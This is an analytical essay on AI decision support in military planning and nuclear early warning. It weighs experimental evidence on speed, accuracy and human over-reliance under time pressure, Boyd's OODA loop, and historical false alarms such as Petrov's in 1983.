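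An approver in a targeting cell may wait days for a damage assessment, so learning which source was at fault is presumably harder. But the study was a small one of video game players, and its "best" strategy is the one that scored highest in the recorded games. The poorly trained advisers also appeared only in the easiest games, so the effects of bad advice and weak opponents can't be separated.

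### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had up to two weeks to build planning tools, which military battle managers then tried on simulated problems. The official figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

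| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Three times as many valid ones | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Accuracy "on par" with humans |
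| DASH 3, September | Plan operations across air, sea, space and cyberspace | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No overall figure | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for humans |

In the first experiment, the battle managers always worked without the tools first and then solved similar problems with them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster.

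Major General Robert Claude gave a less flattering account of the second. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. This doesn't contradict the official claim of equal accuracy, because people also write unworkable plans.

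Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before a possible adjustment. If that rate applied to these solutions, about 90 of the 300 for each problem would be invalid. A person spending a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000, so in practice software would have to choose which few to show, and the staff would depend on it to rank the plans as well as produce them.

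In DASH 3, the best tool was both much faster and more accurate than the staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages to read beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The best tool's developers had reformatted all the data so that the tool could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

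The comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human result. The best human team might have done much better than 48 per cent, and the worst tool much worse than 97 per cent.

Even so, a tool that cuts planning from 19 minutes to one leaves 18 minutes in which someone could check the plan without making the process slower than before. The published results don't show how well people used that opportunity, and they include no figures for how often operators accepted an unworkable plan or rejected a good one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust. That trust is reasonable if she could tell which parts of the plans still needed work.

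### Experiments that vary the time limit

None of these military experiments shows whether the same person would accept more bad advice with less time, and the better evidence on this comes from civilians. The West Point rounds lasted 7 or 10 seconds, but the researchers didn't report results separately for the two lengths. The naval game gave everyone 30 seconds, and the DASH results don't compare deadlines.

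In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people prescribe medicine to imaginary sick aliens by following logical rules. Some received the AI's recommendation before answering, some gave their own answer first, some had no help, and the rest had a mixture. An experiment with 316 people used on-screen timers in half of its design. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first over-relied on it more and answered faster than those in the other conditions. Without timers, this difference didn't appear.

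An earlier experiment with 159 people switched timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed fairly stable even without the timers. If soldiers react the same way, a crew that has rushed through a busy hour may keep rushing when the queue clears. However, the participants solved puzzles for only 20 minutes in total, with no lives at stake.

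In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong advice. The time limit didn't make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

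Because the experts gave numbers, the researchers could measure how far each one moved towards the advice:

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it completely. An earlier paper by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports average reliance of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. An expert who first said 40 per cent and saw the AI say 60 would move to 49.8 in the first case and 51 in the second. That is a small shift. Moving about halfway is also roughly what a rational person would do with independent advice as good as their own. The two papers probably draw on the same sessions, since 28 experts and 20 images make exactly the 560 estimates in the earlier one, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

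Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on it more under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, treats the increase as well established. In its experiment, two groups of 20 people built web applications with AI tools, one group with a one-hour deadline and the other with four hours. The researchers used the deadlines to check a new measure of reliance, expecting the hurried group to score higher. Because this check assumes that time pressure increases reliance, the experiment can't also serve as independent proof that it does.

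Nobody has published how many more wrong recommendations trained approvers let through when review time falls from, say, two minutes to twenty seconds, although this is the figure that matters most. Armed forces could measure it in exercises by giving the same approvers the same mix of cases under both time limits. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect somewhat more over-reliance under pressure, but any claim about how much more is a guess.

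### Remedies and their time costs

Training would delay decisions during a battle less than the other remedies, because it takes place beforehand. The evidence that it works is suggestive at best. The cadets did well, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but neither study compared trained people with similar people who hadn't had the training. A useful course would probably include examples of the tool failing, since the Patriot crew's training hadn't covered false alarms.

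A displayed confidence figure takes perhaps a few seconds to read, and the cadets' response to the "extensively tested" adviser suggests that such information influences people. In that experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it. A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate for the cases at hand, unlike the 95 per cent score for the detector whose flags in the valley were mostly wrong. Parakh and Feigh showed confidence scores to half their players but didn't report whether the scores helped. Those scores measured how strongly the software favoured an action, not the chance that the action was good.

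In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of written explanation shown with an AI's prediction changed how much people relied on the AI, but not their overall accuracy. People relied on correct predictions more than on incorrect ones, most clearly when they saw the prediction with no explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations also made them much slower, and the real delay was longer than the measured one because the clock started only after the full text had appeared.

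The best-supported remedy for over-reliance is to have people make their own judgment before they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work that found this reduces over-reliance, and their own analysis suggests that it could improve accuracy among people prone to over-reliance by slowing them down. They could identify such people in advance, because over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted it in the second. However, experts who have already worked out an answer may pay too little attention to good advice. The evidence on whether judging first takes longer is mixed, and one study found no difference in time compared with seeing the advice first.

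Everyone in the West Point experiment made their own judgment before seeing the automated advice, which may have reduced automation bias. Maven's analysts instead see the software's detection, marked by a yellow box, before they form a view. Hiding the box until they have made a judgment would lose much of the software's help with searching, so a command might hide it only for the final identification of a target.

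Planted errors are a good way to measure reviewers' performance, and most of these experiments depend on them. It is less clear whether they also improve that performance, and none of these studies tested this. If people become careless with consistently accurate systems, an occasional planted error might keep them alert, but it might also make them reject sound advice.

Small delays can matter a lot when an approver is busy. The table applies the earlier queueing formula to one approver who takes a minute per review and receives 45 real cases an hour. The added times are assumptions because the studies don't give figures for targeting.

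| Remedy | Assumed cost | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| None, or training beforehand | No extra time per case | 4 minutes |
| Planted errors | One extra case for every 20 real ones | 4.7 minutes |
| Displayed confidence | 3 seconds per case | 4.9 minutes |
| Written explanation | 10 seconds per case | 9.3 minutes |
| Judging before seeing the advice | 15 seconds per case | 20 minutes |

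Fifteen seconds of extra thought adds 16 minutes to the average delay because it leaves the approver with almost no spare time. A commander who saw only the delay would probably abandon the remedy within a day. With a second approver and the cases split evenly, both could judge first and the average delay would be about 2.4 minutes, which is shorter than with one approver and no remedy.

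## Does deciding faster give a military advantage?

A commander who appoints a second approver has one fewer trained officer for other work, so the choice depends on how much saving a minute helps. Many officers assume it helps a great deal because they believe the side that decides faster tends to win. They usually credit this idea to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd taught air combat in Nevada, where he bet anyone $40 that they could start behind him and he would outmanoeuvre them within 40 seconds. He reportedly never lost the bet. After retiring in 1975, he developed a theory of conflict from what he knew about dogfights. He presented it in briefings of up to 15 hours but never published it as a book. His slides appeared long after his death in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018).

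Boyd's theory starts with a fighter aircraft that can gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent, and so can choose when to engage. He generalised this to all conflict, arguing that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. People now call this cycle the OODA loop.

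Suppose a pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn left, works out where it is heading, decides to cut it off and banks. By then the enemy has turned right, so the pilot's move suits a situation that no longer exists. The pilot has to start again from a worse position. After a few rounds, the pilot no longer has an accurate picture of the fight. Boyd expected someone in this position to become confused, overreact to some things and underreact to others, and finally collapse.

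The speed that matters here is relative to the adversary's. Boyd wanted both to shorten the time his own side needed and to lengthen the time the adversary needed. Jamming a radio or planting a false report can therefore help as much as a faster computer.

Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the OODA loop. Orientation is the picture of the world that people use to make sense of what they see, and it comes from their heredity, culture, previous experience and present circumstances. It shapes what they notice, which options occur to them and how they act. The crew of the USS Vincennes completed the loop in under four minutes, but they wrongly believed that the airliner approaching them was an attacking fighter.

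Boyd was also sceptical about solving command problems with equipment. He complained that after failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, the armed forces responded with more sensors, computers and displays. He preferred that people train together in varied situations until they trusted one another and understood events in the same way, which would save time because they would have less to explain. Software that shows everyone the same map provides part of this shared understanding, but two officers can look at the same map and expect different things to happen next.

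### What doctrine made of it

In the last version of Boyd's diagram, from 1995, arrows run from orientation directly to action and back to observation, so an experienced person can act without a separate decision. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, points out that Boyd never drew the familiar picture of four arrows in a circle. Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* criticises US defence planners for using the wrong picture, although much of their doctrine is based on the loop.

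*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual, presents the loop as the command and control process itself. It claims that in any conflict, whoever can consistently and effectively go round the loop faster gains an ever-increasing advantage. Speed alone is not enough, because a side that quickly repeats the same mistake gains nothing. Elsewhere in the manual, the Corps warns that too much information is as bad as too little, and that commanders can judge their own system only in relation to the enemy's. People tend to drop such qualifications, and INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, notes that they often reduce Boyd's work to the conclusion that the shorter loop always wins.

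The evidence for Boyd's theory is weaker than its influence suggests. His three opening examples are the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in Korea, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and Israel's hostage rescue in Uganda in 1976. He chose these examples because they fit the theory, and the effect of tempo is hard to separate from the effects of training, surprise and enemy mistakes. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* reports that some scholars doubt whether lessons from air combat apply to whole wars, and that one critic accused Boyd of a fraudulent reading of history. The article rejects that accusation as overblown but concedes that Boyd was not a professional historian.

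Another objection is that armies don't take the four steps in turn. They observe and orient all the time but decide only occasionally. If so, there may be no single cycle to time, which is a problem for the claim that completing it before the enemy gives an advantage.

### The argument for automated support

The case for using software to speed up decisions rests on four premises:

1. The side that completes its cycle first gains an advantage.
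2. Decision time is what holds the cycle back.
3. Automation shortens decision time without making decisions worse.
4. The opponent cannot match the gain or exploit it.

If all four conditions hold, a force should buy the software. If one fails, the software may still be useful, but faster decisions alone don't prove that it is.

### Finishing first

The premise is most convincing when each side is trying to destroy the other. Suppose two artillery batteries discover each other at the same moment, and the first to fire accurately destroys the other. Each takes a varying time to fire, with averages of a minutes for the first battery and b for the second. If the times vary as in the queueing formula, the first battery's chance of firing first is

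b ÷ (a + b).

If both batteries average ten minutes, the first battery's chance is 50 per cent. Cutting its average to five minutes raises that chance to 67 per cent, and cutting it to one minute raises it to 91 per cent. Speed also matters against a missile launcher that stops only briefly to fire. The Marine Corps Association's *Warfighting Through Data-Centricity* quotes the Marines' main doctrine, which calls consistently faster decisions a tremendous and often decisive advantage.

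Speed matters less in many military decisions than it does in this duel. A bridge won't move while a commander decides whether to strike it, and an insurgent may gain more by waiting for foreign troops to go home than by acting quickly. US forces in Afghanistan lost a 20-year war even though they could often strike within minutes of finding a target.

Supporters of faster decisions can fairly reply that no one promised speed would make up for a bad strategy, and that losing every duel would not have helped. But this reply limits the advantage of speed to cases where the time window is about to close or the enemy is about to act. In other cases, a force can be slower than its opponent without being worse off.

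### Faster guns and the supply of shells

There is also good evidence that decisions can take up much of the cycle. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021), a paper for the research organisation MITRE, reports that the US Army cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in a 2020 test. The software found and located the targets, and a person approved the shot. The result describes one test engagement.

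Even if that result held in war, other steps would soon take up most of the time. With an aircraft ten minutes away, deciding 60 times faster would cut the total from 30 minutes to a little over ten, making the strike about three times faster.

In their study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to resupply as another limit. Maven has made the Army's artillery process so much faster that guns could soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

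Suppose an artillery unit has 600 shells in stock, receives 300 more a day and uses ten on each fire mission. If its headquarters approves 30 missions a day, deliveries replace the shells it fires. If software lets the headquarters approve 90 missions a day, the unit needs 900 shells a day. It has enough for the first day, but from the second day on, deliveries limit it to 30 missions. Over five days, tripling the approval rate raises the total from 150 missions to 210, an increase of 40 per cent.

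The extra 60 missions all come on the first day, when they might stop an attack. A faster headquarters can also compare 90 possible targets and fire its limited shells at the best 30. The software would then improve the choice of targets, and the approvers would have no reason to hurry through all 90.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to apply the same kind of software to the supply chain. At present, staff forecast how much ammunition the guns will need and collect reports of what each unit has left. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then write an order by hand and plan the delivery, checking the state of the roads and consulting the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross. Maven already holds the list of coming targets. If it also had data on stocks, trucks and routes, it could continually update a draft order and produce a delivery plan in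 minutes, much as parcel companies do.

No such system exists yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think building the software would be easier than obtaining the data, because individual units keep much of it in their own spreadsheets and slides. Better planning also helps only with problems that poor planning caused. If the trucks can carry 300 shells a day but a fifth go to units that don't need them, accurate reports would raise useful deliveries from 240 to 300, but the Army would need more trucks to deliver more than that.

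Intelligence has a similar problem. Convery warns that better collection will give analysts more to digest and could make them the bottleneck. He proposes automating their work too, which would move the delay to whoever reads the results.

### Speed without worse decisions

The Air Force's planning experiments offer the strongest support for the third premise because, in the last experiment, the best tool was faster than the staff and more often right. Tests of people working with automated advice are less reassuring, and nobody has published how trained approvers' error rates change as review time falls.

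In the duel, deciding faster helps only if accuracy does not fall too far. When both batteries take ten minutes, the first battery has a 50 per cent chance of firing before the second. If it aims correctly 90 per cent of the time, its chance of firing first and hitting is 45 per cent. If it takes only five minutes but aims correctly 60 per cent of the time, it fires first more often, but its chance of doing both falls to 40 per cent. If its accuracy fell only to 80 per cent, that chance would rise to 53 per cent.

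That calculation counts a miss only as a lost opportunity. If the shells land on a village, the trade is much worse.

Convery expects people to accept automated analysis as they accept satellite navigation, by comparing its results with their own in peacetime until they feel little need to question them. He also recommends regular sampling to detect tampering. The sampling would have to continue in wartime, because an enemy has good reason to wait until then to tamper with the software.

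### An opponent who adapts

The discussion so far has not considered how the enemy might respond to the software. Boyd would have found this omission strange, since disrupting the opponent's understanding of events was a large part of his method.

Deception becomes more attractive when the opponent responds automatically and in the same way each time. In the valley, the detector flagged 18 real launchers and 49 other vehicles, so 27 per cent of its flags were right. If the enemy puts out 40 inflatable launchers and the software flags 90 per cent of them, the 36 extra false flags reduce that share to 17 per cent. If hurried approvers accept every flag and ten shells are fired at each target, the decoys also use up 360 shells. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College's *War Room*, argues that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action, which leaves out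 the reflection that might expose a trick.

Decoys have long fooled people, and software may be better at spotting some of them, for example by detecting that a launcher gives off no heat. Developers can also retrain the software. But if an army uses the same detector everywhere, the enemy could reuse a trick that works against it, whereas a trick that works on one tired analyst may not work on the next.

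The enemy can respond more simply by buying similar software. Both batteries in the duel then take one minute to decide, and each fires first half the time, as it did when both took ten. Neither side has gained an advantage, and both have less time to avoid a mistake.

Neither side can safely slow down again on its own, because a battery that takes ten minutes fires first only 9 per cent of the time against an opponent that takes one. Convery argues more generally that when both sides use AI, neither commander can choose alone to slow down. He concludes that both will have to trust their machines to some extent. One could equally conclude that the two sides have a reason to agree on limits, though each would need a way to check that the other was keeping them.

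A temporary lead in speed can still be worth having if it decides a battle before the other side catches up. An army can also make some decisions quickly and take its time over others. A headquarters has to respond to an incoming rocket immediately, but if it spends an hour checking an address before an attack it chose to launch, the enemy usually gains very little.

In the worst case, both systems work as intended and together produce a war that neither government wanted. Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, each with software that recommends a slightly stronger response to whatever the other does: a radar lock, a warning shot, a strike on a drone, a strike on a ship. If people take ten minutes over each step, the crisis has escalated by two steps when national leaders join a call after 20 minutes. If each step takes one minute, it has escalated by 20. Every commander may have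 approved a response that looked proportionate to the other side's last move.

White proposes that commanders become "architects of restraint" before the fighting starts. In the strait, they might let the software recommend anything up to a warning shot but require a named admiral to approve any strike on a crewed ship. An opponent who learned of the rule could exploit the pause. Whether the pause is worth that risk depends on how much damage the opponent could do in it, which may be considerable for a single ship but is probably tolerable for a whole fleet.

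Keeping AI to low-level tasks may not prevent such a crisis. James Johnson, a scholar at the University of Aberdeen, argues that limiting automated decisions to the tactical level will do little to contain their strategic effects. For example, a ship's crew that shoots down an airliner has made a tactical decision that two governments then have to deal with.

### Nuclear warning

Giving leaders more time to decide is hardest when the warning is of a nuclear attack, because the missile's flight time limits how long they have. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes or less. Detecting the launch, assessing it and transmitting orders use up part of that time. Analysts commonly estimate that a US president would have five to ten minutes to decide whether to launch before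 the missiles arrived. Convery notes that hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and are harder to track, may shorten the warning further.

Three false alarms show how people have used those minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and at other American headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though President Carter was not aboard. Officers took about six minutes to check the data coming directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The false warning appeared because exercise data had somehow got into the live warning system.

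On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, different headquarters saw different totals, and the sensors had detected nothing. Officers called off the alert within minutes. A faulty 46-cent chip had been putting the digit 2 into messages in place of zeros, and it did so again three days later.

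Robert Gates, later the US secretary of defense, recounts in his memoirs that an aide called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at home at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, and then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president had three to seven minutes after a launch to order retaliation. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The hour of the calls fits the June 1980 alarm better than the 1979 one, which many people connect with the story.

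The third alarm came from a new Soviet satellite warning system, which reported shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Within about five minutes he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing, although they could not have confirmed an attack until the missiles rose above the horizon several minutes later. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and that he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

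Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. The story came out only in the 1990s and rests largely on his memory and that of a former commander. Still, automated support would change a job like his, which was to interpret a machine's warning for people who had less time than he did.

### More time to think, or an earlier commitment

In all three cases people had an interpretation within seconds, and it was wrong. They avoided disaster because they could check it against other evidence, such as the raw sensor data, another headquarters' screen or the lack of radar detections.

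The odds formula from the valley shows how much such a comparison helps. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 1 per cent. If an independent radar with the same error rates also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the starting odds would be higher during a crisis. Relations were very bad in September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner.

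Whether software gives leaders more time depends on which step it speeds up. Suppose satellites detect a launch in the first minute and analysts finish assessing it at minute 6. Radar detects the missiles at minute 15, and its operators need three minutes to interpret the result. If leaders can order their own launch no later than minute 20, they have two minutes to decide with evidence from both satellites and radar.

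If software finishes the satellite assessment at minute 2, leaders gain four minutes, but all four come before the radars can detect anything. They could use that time to talk to advisers or call the other government, but they could also commit themselves early, on the kind of evidence that misled the machine in 1983. Wood and colleagues include action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, among the tendencies that decision support may worsen. If the software instead interprets the radar data at once, leaders have both satellite and radar evidence for five minutes instead of two, which is a good argument for automating that step.

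A rule against launching before a second kind of sensor confirms the attack would have no disadvantage in this example. The rule would be harder to follow if the missile came from a submarine, because it might land before there was time for both confirmation and discussion.

The deadline also comes partly from policy. Leaders have to decide before impact only if they want to fire their land-based missiles before losing them, or fear that nobody will be left to give the order. Missile submarines at sea would very probably survive and could retaliate hours later. A government that relied on these submarines and on a secure chain of succession could wait. It might lose its silos, but its leaders would gain far more time to decide than any software could give them.

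### Official positions on nuclear use

Governments mostly promise to keep a human in control, but their wording differs in important ways. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't mention the information the decision would be based on. Russia did not join either the commitment with Britain and France or the US-China statement.

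In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. Senator Slotkin's 2026 bill would add a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

None of these texts rules out using AI in early warning, and US commanders want to use it for that. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

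The 2022 commitment would cover an officer in Petrov's position, because his report informs the leader's decision. The Biden–Xi statement would allow a government to replace him with software that sends its assessment directly to the leader, because a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
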